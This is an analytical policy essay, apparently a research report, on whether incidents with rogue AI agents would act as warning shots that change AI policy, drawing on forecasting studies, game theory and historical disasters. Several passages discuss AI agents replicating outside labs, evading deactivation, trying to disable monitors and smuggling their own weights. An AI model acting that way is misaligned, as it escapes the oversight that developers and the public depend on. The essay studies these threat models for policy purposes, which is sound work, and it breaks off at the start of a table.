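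Embedded evaluators could answer questions that published totals leave open. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checked each action before it happened. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* The sample included more than a billion decisions, so it blocked over 21,000 of them. Outsiders can't tell whether those were clumsy file deletions or attempts to disable the monitor, but an evaluator with an employee's access could check.

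Even if evaluators learn the answer, the public might not hear it. METR had more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get, though not unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models, and it still could not publish most of its best evidence. Evaluators working inside a lab would face the same problem unless their contracts let them publish a few agreed measures without the company's approval. The pledges are also voluntary, so a lab could withdraw its invitation when the findings became uncomfortable.

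### The case for saying less

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The argument is self-interested but serious. If disclosing one lab's discovery let five others double their pace, it would increase the danger it was meant to reveal.

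But the argument applies much more to the causes of the acceleration than to its size. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and nobody can work out a training method from that figure, 1.9. A lab could also publish the dates on which it finishes training its largest models, or how far the best of them is ahead of its products, without explaining how it built them. It could give the details to a government agency or to evaluators bound by confidentiality.

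Security is a harder problem, because disclosure can alert thieves to a model they didn't know existed, and a government office that holds detailed reports from every lab would itself be a target. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* concedes that secrecy gives some protection. It compares proper disclosure to how researchers handle a newly found software flaw, which they report to those who can fix it before telling everyone else. On this view, labs should publish how they decide to build and use more powerful models and how they would disclose dangerous abilities, but they need not necessarily announce each ability as soon as it appears. METR also wants much stronger protection for whistleblowers, because without it the public would have little assurance that labs were following those policies.

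Reporting also takes time from people who could be doing safety work. That burden seems modest for the largest labs, which already collect most of these figures, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Interpreting the figures is a bigger difficulty. METR and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure what the redacted evidence meant, and a single published number can look far more certain than it is, so it would help to publish the range with it.

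Revealing the size of the acceleration also carries some risk. METR's estimate tells a rival that somebody has probably doubled their speed, and that may be enough to make it try to do the same, even though the estimate doesn't explain how.

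## Would trouble from weak agents persuade people of the larger danger?

Suppose investigators confirm that 1,000 copies of an agent are running on other people's servers with nobody controlling them. They would then have good evidence that agents can replicate outside a lab, and that hosting companies, payment services and model sellers do not reliably stop them. They would have much weaker evidence that a far more capable system inside a lab would deceive its developers, and almost none about how soon such a system might exist.

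What an outbreak of weak rogue agents implies about stronger systems depends heavily on how it began. If a student downloaded an open model and told it to survive for as long as it could, the agents did what they were told, and the main lesson is that someone will always give such instructions. If the agents escaped from a company that had trained them not to, that training failed, and the company probably trains its stronger models in much the same way. One participant in a forum discussion suggested that catching a model smuggling its own weights out of a lab and defeating security measures could be an adequate warning, because hardly anything except misalignment would explain it. Unfortunately, the student seems the likelier source, since one person could start an outbreak as a prank with a free download.

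Evidence for a claim also counts for little if people would expect to see it whether or not the claim is true. Someone who thinks of AI as an ordinary technology may have already assumed that stray agents would turn up, as computer worms did. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The new odds of the claim are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind.

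### What sceptics said would move them

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the worried participants.

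The sceptics and the worried experts were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks they read, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

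The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts. One question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
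| Chance of catastrophe, at the start of the study | 0.1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if evaluators reach this conclusion | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.1% | 22.78% |

People who write about warning shots often correctly cite the sceptics' move from 0.1 to 1 percent. The odds go from 1:999 to 1:99, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. A sceptic who held all the median views would think evaluators had about a 10 percent chance of finding these abilities by 2030 if AI was going to cause a catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance if it was not.

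The same evidence would raise a less sceptical person's estimate by much more. A ratio of 10 would take someone from 1 percent to 9 percent, or from 10 percent to 53 percent. The median sceptic would need three such findings to reach even odds, and the findings would have to be independent. Three outbreaks of similar agents would not meet that condition, because each would provide largely the same evidence.

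But the question was about a test result, not an outbreak. One sceptic pointed out that evaluators could conclude that models "barely" had these abilities without any such agent existing in the wild, and that the finding would probably prompt people to improve their safeguards. Even the replication tests of 2025 and 2026 probably don't meet the question's requirements, since the targets were easy and AISI doubted that models would succeed outside the laboratory. An outbreak would be stronger evidence of ability than any test, but it might also reassure people if police cleared it up within a week.

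Participants in the study also considered two separate events in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. After about an hour's thought, the median sceptic said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 1.3 percent. This is hardly more than the 1 percent for the test result, which suggests that sceptics might take a good demonstration nearly as seriously as a disaster.

### How much weight the tenfold figure can bear

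The figure of 10 is unreliable. Participants had also answered a nearly identical replication question in about ten minutes, and the median sceptic's forecast rose only about 2.5-fold, to 0.25 percent. Longer thought may have made the finding seem more alarming, but with 11 people in a group, a few unusual answers can also shift the median a lot. Even after the longer exercise, one sceptic's forecast would have risen only from 0.20 to 0.22 percent.

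The quick forecasts also allow a rough comparison between replication and progress inside labs. Participants imagined that the computing power needed to match the best performance on a leading benchmark fell to a hundredth within a month. Both groups tended to see this as a sign that AI could improve itself. The median sceptic's forecast rose to 0.3 percent, slightly more than for replication in the same format. So sceptics seem to take evidence of self-improvement about as seriously as evidence of replication. If weak replicators make a better warning, it is because outsiders are more likely to see them.

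The worried experts disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would have become more worried because dangerous AI would be closer than they had thought, and one added ten percentage points for that reason. Others would have become less worried because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. These reactions roughly cancelled out, so the median stayed at 25 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that answering this question would bring the camps closer together than answering any other, but only slightly. They illustrate the typical effect with a worried expert and a sceptic, whose gap of 22.7 percentage points would narrow by about 1.2 points on average. Most of that narrowing comes from the expert becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. If evaluators did find these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the expert would become much more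 worried and the sceptic hardly at all.

Who reports an outbreak also matters. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast if three of five prominent alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. This suggests that an outbreak confirmed only by organisations that have warned about AI for years would persuade fewer sceptics than one confirmed by a bank's fraud department or a police force.

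None of these people was chosen to represent legislators or voters, who won't spend 80 hours on the subject, and people don't always predict their own reactions well. Still, a rise to 1 percent could matter a great deal, although some proponents of drastic action find it disappointingly small. One sceptic in the study thought a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high". Sceptics and worried experts can therefore support the same law while disagreeing about the odds.

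### Grading weak replicators as a warning

The checklist introduced in the first section did not grade rogue AI, so the grades below are new and not its authors'.

| Condition | Grade for weak replicators | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain | Nobody has verified such a population, but models are getting better at replicating |
| Timely | Uncertain | Weak agents would probably appear before unstoppable ones, but the labs' systems could already be far ahead |
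| Visceral | Fail | Most victims would see a strange bill or a refunded card payment |
| Sudden | Fail | Reports would probably trickle in over months |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | An ownerless population would be new, but the public has now heard a lot about "rogue" agents |
| Attributed to AI | Pass, after a delay | Early cases would look like ordinary crime, but experts could examine a captured copy |
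| Causing backlash | Uncertain | Victims might want limits on AI, or better AI to protect them |
| Response available | Pass for replicators, uncertain for labs | Better identity checks would hinder the agents but would not slow research inside a lab |

The main advantage of weak replicators over other possible warnings is that they are easier to attribute to AI. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the virus might contain no trace of that help, and the evidence could be spread over several accounts with different AI companies. A replicator would still be running, so investigators could copy it, watch it pay for a server and show a judge its instructions. The hard part would be recognising the first one, but after that few people could seriously deny that AI was involved.

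Disruption of daily life seems to impress people more than technical sophistication. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack was remarkable but made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol. Similarly, one agent that accidentally locked a hospital's appointment system might alarm the public more than ten thousand that competently stole card numbers.

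Backlash could depend on who made the model the agents were running. American voters might want to restrict an American company if the model were its own, but if it were an open Chinese model, many of the same voters might conclude that American labs should hurry. In either case, labs could sell their strongest models to people defending against the agents.

An outbreak would probably produce some response, but one aimed at outbreaks. It would make rules on renting servers easy to justify, but a separate argument would be needed for rules on research that had hurt nobody.

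### How people could learn the wrong lesson

The forecasting study gives some support to Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. The worried experts considered the same hypothetical finding, and some took it as bad news while others took it as good. If people who had thought about AI risk for years could not agree on what the finding meant, a parliament is unlikely to agree either.

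A second objection is that a clumsy AI's failure may not show how a far stronger one would behave. Some people who expect superintelligence to be fatal argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not make the mistakes that expose a weak one. The public would therefore see only agents that lose. After five successful clean-ups, officials might reasonably feel that they had become good at handling rogue AIs, although they had never faced one that could plan around them.

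This objection is right that the behaviour of weak agents doesn't show what stronger models would do, but it is weaker if the cause of that behaviour is also present in stronger models. If investigators found that ordinary training had given the weak agents a goal nobody intended, and that labs used the same training on stronger models, the failure would be relevant to those models too. It would not be relevant if they found only that a prankster had instructed the agents to misbehave. A good investigation of the cause could therefore do more to persuade people than a larger outbreak.

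Even people who accept the connection may not conclude that AI development should slow down. One pessimist in the forum discussion expected a warning shot to make people swap one false hope for another. Someone who had trusted a lab's safety training might see it fail and then put the same trust in monitoring software. Monitoring may well be better, but that person would be no more inclined to support stopping development.

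Repetition could also make the trouble seem normal. If monthly losses to rogue agents grew by 5 percent a month, no month would look much worse than the last, but after a year the losses would be about 80 percent higher. Armed robots have come to seem normal in a similar way. Ukrainian forces have used ground robots in assaults without infantry, and in April 2026 they captured a position with unmanned machines alone. A few decades ago this would have sounded like science fiction, but the press mostly covered it as defence industry news.

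### Agreeing in advance what would count

If people interpret an event according to what they already believe, the best answer to these objections is to discuss what the event would mean before it happens. A sceptical minister might agree in writing that if agents survived a month of coordinated attempts to remove them, the government would require labs to report on their internal models. Gwern's objection would then be much weaker, because the minister would have chosen the conclusion before seeing the evidence.

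Such agreements need thresholds low enough to be useful. One AI researcher said it would take an AI seizing control of a data centre to change their mind, and the person who reported this thought that would probably be too late. Asking early at least reveals when a threshold is too high. Advocates could then press for a lower one, such as an agent restoring itself after administrators delete it, and try to arrange a demonstration.

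Preparation can also backfire. People with a bill ready will be tempted to call the first suspicious botnet the warning they predicted. If a criminal gang turns out to be running it, sceptics will remember the false alarm. A prepared group therefore needs investigators who can determine within days whether an agent has an owner, at least as much as it needs draft legislation.

Repeated crises caused by rogue agents might even help, because governments would have to keep cooperating. American and Chinese officials might begin by exchanging the addresses of infected servers. After a year they would know each other, have a working hotline and perhaps share records of who rents large numbers of chips. Those records would also help them check compliance with an agreement to limit AI training.

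This could happen even if the public loses interest. Banks keep large fraud departments although card fraud rarely makes the front page, and an office that hunts rogue agents could likewise outlast the public alarm that led to its creation. Its weak point is its remit, because officials who spend every day on stray agents may have neither the authority nor the time to look inside a lab. They could also come to rely on a lab's help so much that they avoid offending it. The scenario works best if governments write oversight of labs into the arrangement at the start, while people are still frightened.

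### When a warning speeds up the race

A warning might not slow the labs down, even if it convinced everyone running them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes this argument using a model of two competitors.

Each competitor can deploy a powerful AI system first, as the leader, or let the other do so and become the follower. The system is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both competitors suffer a loss of *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

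- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A competitor is indifferent between the two roles when their expected payoffs are equal. The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same on both sides, so it cancels. The lowest value of *V* at which going first is worthwhile is therefore *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*.

An invented example shows how perverse this is. Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and the winner takes everything. If the system is worth 30, the leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. If a warning shot then doubles their estimate of *D* to 200, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 40. Leading is still better than following by 14, the same margin as before.

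The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive. A more destructive war makes attacking less attractive but doesn't change the payoff from waiting, so the disaster term does not cancel and fear of war deters each side from attacking.

A warning can speed up the race if each competitor thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a lab believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. Going first then has an extra benefit of 5 percent of *D*, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". The premium grows with *D*, so the labs most frightened by the warning would have the strongest reason to hurry. With *D* at 100, the lab would deploy once its system was worth 6.25, compared with 12.5 if it thought both systems equally safe. With *D* at 200, it would be willing to deploy a system worth nothing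 to keep the rival from going first.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion relies on some strong assumptions, most importantly that if one competitor waits, the other deploys. In the example, a competitor that waits loses 20 only because its rival deploys. If waiting led the rival to wait too, both would get zero, which is better than losing 6, and a higher *D* would make restraint more attractive. The paper acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches this more hopeful result for competitors who can still choose whether to race, but argues that its own model fits a race already under way. A warning might therefore do much more good if it comes while competitors still believe their rivals might wait.

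The model also treats a warning as news about how bad a disaster would be. People would probably learn at least as much from an outbreak of rogue agents about how likely a disaster is, and π does not cancel out. If both competitors' estimates of safety fell from 80 to 40 percent, the value at which they would deploy would double from 12.5 to 25, because an unsafe system wins no prize. Warnings that reveal a flaw in how labs train their models should therefore help more than warnings that are merely frightening, though not if each lab decided that only its rival had the flaw.

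Finally, the winner has to take almost all of the prize. Giving the follower a quarter of it would also double the threshold to 25. Making the leader post a deposit of 50, and lose it if the system proved unsafe, would have the same effect because only the leader would bear that cost. According to the paper, a warning shot could still work if it led governments to impose liability or share the prize. A deposit large enough to cover the ruin of both competitors is impossible in practice, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold.

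Letting competitors see into each other's labs has mixed effects. A leading lab that can verify its rival is two years behind can spend some of that time on safety. But a lab that sees its rival is weeks from deploying may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything, so the paper recommends combining inspection with prize-sharing. If the paper is right, persuading the people who run the labs is not enough, because each of them could believe the warning completely and still see no safe way to stop alone.

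## When have disasters and near misses changed policy?

If no lab can safely stop alone, governments would have to make the labs stop together. Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. COVID-19 killed far more people, but five years later governments had agreed on one new treaty, which nobody can directly enforce. The difference seems to come more from what people had prepared beforehand than from the size of the disaster.

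### How a policy window opens and closes

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard account of policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. A disaster or a shocking statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists spend years working on proposals, often before anyone else cares about them. Elections, interest groups and the public mood determine what politicians will support. Major change becomes possible when a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and politicians will support it, though a determined person or group, a "policy entrepreneur", usually has to connect the three.

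The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start of such a window. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes, and European legislators amended their draft AI Act. But the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration.

Kingdon also explained why windows close. People may feel they have dealt with the problem, advocates who get nowhere may give up, another event may take over the news, sympathetic officials may change jobs, or nobody may have a workable proposal. Suppose a minister responds to a wave of AI fraud by ordering a six-month review of server rental. The minister can truthfully say the government has acted, but by the time the review ends there may be a new minister and a different crisis. A law would have set up an agency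 with staff, deadlines and a budget to continue the work, which otherwise depends on somebody choosing to keep doing it.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied disasters as "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest greater harm to come, and that affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time, so established interests have less chance to establish their own account of what happened first.

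He found that similar disasters could affect policy very differently, depending on who was organised to use them. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group of specialists, so when Congress discussed them, it talked mostly about relief for the victims rather than how to prepare for the next one.

An outbreak of weak replicators would probably be too slow and scattered to fit Birkland's definition. The Hugging Face breach fits better, but the companies knew about it before the public did and could decide how to describe it.

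### Four warnings and what followed

| Case | Harm | Attribution | Remedy at hand | Existing institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible radiation release; about 140,000 people left their homes | Clear | Better training and emergency planning | A national regulator | Domestic reform, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across Europe; about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Clear within days | Rules on warning and helping other countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Two conventions within five months |
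| Ozone hole, 1985 | A threat to health, mostly still to come | Strong scientific evidence | Substitutes for the chemicals | The UN Environment Programme | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Millions of deaths | Origin disputed | Vaccines within a year, but no agreed way to prevent the next pandemic | The World Health Organization | An agreement in 2025 with no direct enforcement |

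In these cases, the amount of harm was a poor predictor of how much policy changed. The ozone hole had hurt few people when governments agreed to restrict an entire class of industrial chemicals. The pandemic led to the least policy change for its size.

Three Mile Island shows how much a near miss can change policy within one country. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident, and officials contradicted each other about the danger. A presidential commission then prompted reforms at the regulator. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. American regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012, although rising costs were part of the reason.

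Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident did not expose a gap in international law. Chernobyl exposed one, because no treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation two days after the explosion, and the Soviet government admitted the disaster only under Swedish pressure.

The IAEA could draft the missing rules quickly because it had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. According to *The Option Space*, probably no other body could have done it in five months. The UN General Assembly lacked the expertise, vetoes could block the Security Council, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union. Three Mile Island had not produced a treaty, but it had led to the creation of an American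 inspection body. After the Chernobyl accident seven years later, the industry copied that body when it formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

However, the two Chernobyl conventions required fairly little of governments. They covered early notification of an accident and assistance after it, and did not close any reactors.

The Montreal Protocol required much more. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. When scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN programme had a framework for talks, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, was developing alternatives that it could sell at a profit, so a ban would hurt its business much less than before. Even the Reagan administration,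 which disliked regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. The world has since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

Governments had several warnings before Covid-19. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they revised the existing International Health Regulations. After Ebola in 2014, experts called for better coordination, but no new treaty followed. In December 2021, countries agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which took them more than three years. The United States stayed out, and the negotiators left questions about sharing pathogens unresolved. The World Health Organization had expertise and members on every side, so having an existing institution is clearly not enough. China and the United States were quarrelling over where the virus had come from, and richer countries put their own vaccine supply first.

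### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, thinks the response to the pandemic indicates how governments would respond to a warning shot from AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted on LessWrong as So8res (2022), he recalled telling people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run. His test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous to study it. Many people consider this work reckless, and he said its supporters were a handful of researchers who find it interesting. Yet he wrote that advocates had achieved approximately nothing despite "valiant effort". If governments would not ban it after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people,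 he saw little hope that they would restrain AI, where the danger is harder to see and enormous commercial interests favour going faster.

This is a good argument against assuming that a big enough disaster will produce a sensible response. But people on LessWrong and the EA Forum pointed out several weaknesses in it as a forecast about AI.

Kokotajlo replied that a government can be bad at one thing and good at something harder. COVID-19 is also only one example. Others suggested that governments did better at slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, fixing the millennium bug and tracking asteroids, sometimes before any disaster had happened. Nuclear weapons are the most interesting case, because many countries had strong reasons to want them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop them spreading and had a lot of leverage over smaller countries, whereas nobody has that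 kind of leverage over the United States and China.

Another participant recalled research suggesting that things are easy to ban when few people want them. Chemical weapons had limited military value, manufacturers could replace CFCs, and few people wanted to clone humans. If so, replicators would be easy to ban, but AI research would be very hard to ban.

Respondents also disagreed about how hard anyone had tried. Congress dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill. One respondent blamed a lack of grassroots support, while another noted that smaller sums had survived. Someone who had worked on the issue in Britain came away thinking that policy was fairly easy to influence. A specialist in institutions said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, and cited an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped win Medicare the power to negotiate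 drug prices. One of Soares's defenders answered that the pandemic tested whether advocates could make a government perform much better than usual, as AI would require, and that they had failed.

This example became a little weaker in May 2025, when President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and paused federally funded work of that kind in the United States until new rules were ready. The order fell far short of a global ban and came more than five years after the pandemic began. It also followed a change of government, which fits Kingdon's account. A disaster can still change policy after the public has largely lost interest, once people who care about it take office, but a response that takes five years could come too late for the next danger.

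### Would labs respond if governments did not?

Alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that they had hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies to be more careful, and had never expected it to work mainly through governments. The Hugging Face breach gives this hope some support, because within two weeks of the attack OpenAI had stopped training and using the model mainly responsible.

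In the same discussion, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland gave rough forecasts that differed on both how likely a warning shot was and how much it would help. Larsen put the chance of one at under 10 percent. If one occurred, he gave an 80 percent chance that developers would shift substantially from capabilities to safety, and a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. The chance of all three was therefore under 5.6 percent. Lifland put the chance of a warning shot at 75 percent. He then gave a 50 percent chance that safety advocates would have a good plan, a 35 percent chance that they would have the influence to carry it out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would turn a world otherwise headed for disaster into one that flourished. His overall estimate was 0.66 percent.

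Nearly all of the gap comes from the last step. If Lifland had used Larsen's 70 percent there, his total would have been about 9 percent. The two were estimating slightly different things, and both wrote quickly, but the comparison suggests that political will isn't enough without a plan that would work if people followed it.

Larsen's 80 percent figure also met with scepticism. He had counted about 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, but another participant did not believe that anything like 30 people there were working to stop AI from killing everyone, and offered to bet against a large shift of resources. A company can also count existing work as safety work, so the real shift may be smaller than the reported one.

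### More bills, and laws in either direction

Mass shootings in the United States provide a better test of whether disasters change policy than a few famous cases do, because there have been many of them and each state has its own legislature. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin used about 25 years of data to compare what state legislatures did after a mass shooting with what they did in other years and with what legislatures in other states did.

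A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, which would mean three more bills in a legislature that normally considers 20. Mass shootings account for a very small share of gun deaths, but each death in one led to dozens of times as many new bills as a death in an ordinary gun homicide. This shows how much more attention a sudden, public event gets than a steady loss of life.

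The shootings reliably led to proposals, but the laws that passed often made guns easier to buy or carry. The number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by about 75 percent where Republicans controlled the legislature. The study found no significant effect on laws in either direction under Democratic control. A supporter of gun rights may sincerely conclude from a shooting that more people need to be armed.

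New restrictions can also provoke resistance after they pass. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing gun laws. Poliquin expected advocates of stricter gun control to do better in future because they were well informed and had specific policies ready, as Kingdon would have predicted.

Most American politicians chose sides on gun policy long ago. AI divides the parties less neatly, so a shock might change more minds. But the study gives reason not to count bills, hearings and speeches as evidence of success. A government that already wanted faster AI development could respond to rogue agents by removing restrictions on the labs that promise to stop such agents.

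### Why a near miss can make people bolder

If a warning shot causes little damage, people may conclude that the danger is small. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not, because they felt safer, though they did not necessarily calculate a lower probability of failure.

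Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study in which members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters made choices about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had escaped damage by chance bought less flood insurance, or none, and were less willing to evacuate.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using threats that included a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster they avoided, and "vulnerable" if they see it as one that almost happened. In a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk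 messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who knew of a previous near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who knew of no near miss or of one that caused obvious harm. Knowing of the harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, which helped explain their choices.

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) concludes from this research that stressing vulnerability only cancels the complacency and leaves people about as cautious as if they had heard nothing. He makes an exception for very vivid near misses, such as Three Mile Island, which the public experienced as an accident.

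Most of the AI incidents of 2026 are easy to interpret as signs of resilience. For example, a spam filter caught Claude's false murder tip, so someone could fairly say that the system worked. But Anthropic also took 72 days to discover what its model had done. The research suggests that people who hear only that the system worked will take fewer precautions than people who never heard of the incident.

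Complacency of this kind can be rational. Sandman points out that safety professionals think they know how many near misses there are for each accident, so they take more near misses to mean more danger. Most people don't know that ratio and learn it as they go. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the chance of a near miss turning into an accident is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. After *n* near misses without an accident, that person should estimate a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance that the next one will turn into an accident, which is about 8 percent after ten near misses and 1 percent after 98.

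The reasoning is sound if later cases resemble the first, but it fails for AI if agents become more capable between incidents.

The experiments mostly asked individuals to imagine a situation, so their results may not apply to legislatures, which have staff, hearings and lobbyists. Evidence from real storms is also less discouraging. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolinians who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

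Organisations can also learn to treat a near miss as a warning. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research finding that NASA catalogued and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the projects. Staff were reporting few near misses when the space shuttle *Columbia* launched on its last flight.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

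Historical examples of warning shots are a biased sample. People remember Chernobyl partly because so much followed from it. As Sandman observes, investigators who look for earlier near misses after an accident nearly always find some, but nobody catalogues the near misses that led nowhere. The Option Space reduces this bias by deliberately including four cases with different results, but it chose them partly because people already cite them in debates about AI. From these cases it derives five conditions for an international agreement: capable institutions, clear attribution, harm across borders, political alignment and an available solution. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four cases cannot show which conditions matter.

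The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA still existed, but governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. One plausible reason is that they had already closed the most obvious gap in international law, the lack of a duty to warn other countries. A new disaster may change policy less if the easiest remedies are already in place.

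A more serious difficulty is that AI may improve faster than governments can negotiate. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow about 2.4-fold in the five months that the Chernobyl conventions took. It would grow 64-fold over the two years between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, and 512-fold over three years of pandemic negotiations. That trend can't be relied on to last three years, but even a much slower one could leave negotiators regulating systems that labs had already replaced. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure. Creating a new institution first would add more time.

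Like Chernobyl's fallout, an outbreak of weak replicators would cross borders almost at once. Any country that captured a copy could examine it independently, as Swedish workers could measure the fallout. As with CFCs, there would be fairly cheap remedies, such as better identity checks on people who rent servers, and few respectable groups would defend the agents.

In other ways, it would be more like the failures. Stolen card numbers and unpaid bills are much less frightening than radiation. The origin could be as contested as that of COVID-19, especially if an unknown person had modified a Chinese model and released it from an American server. Sweden could ask Moscow to explain Chernobyl, but there would be nobody to ask about an agent without an owner. When The Option Space made its comparison, there was also no organization for AI with the IAEA's combination of technical expertise and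 diplomatic standing.

The most likely agreement after such an outbreak would therefore resemble the Chernobyl conventions, with governments promising to warn each other about rogue agents and help remove them. The agreement could include agents that escape from a lab, which would make it harder for a company or government to hide an escape. It would not cover a lab whose models had become much more capable without attacking anybody.

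The ozone hole is a better precedent for unseen capability gains inside AI labs, because a scientific measurement, not a disaster, persuaded governments to act. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is the nearest equivalent to that measurement so far. But ozone scientists published their readings and others could check them by satellite, while most of METR's best evidence is still secret. DuPont also had a substitute for CFCs to sell. A lab told to slow its research would have nothing comparable, and would probably resist as long as its rivals were free to continue.

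## How much did the incidents of 2026 change policy?

By early December 2026, the year's incidents had changed how AI companies ran their tests and what American legislators proposed, but had hardly changed what the law required. Congress had passed none of the main bills on rogue agents or self-improving AI. Most other responses were voluntary, and several that looked like reactions to the Hugging Face breach had begun before it became public.

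| Response | Kind | Date | Whom it binds | Under way before the breach? |
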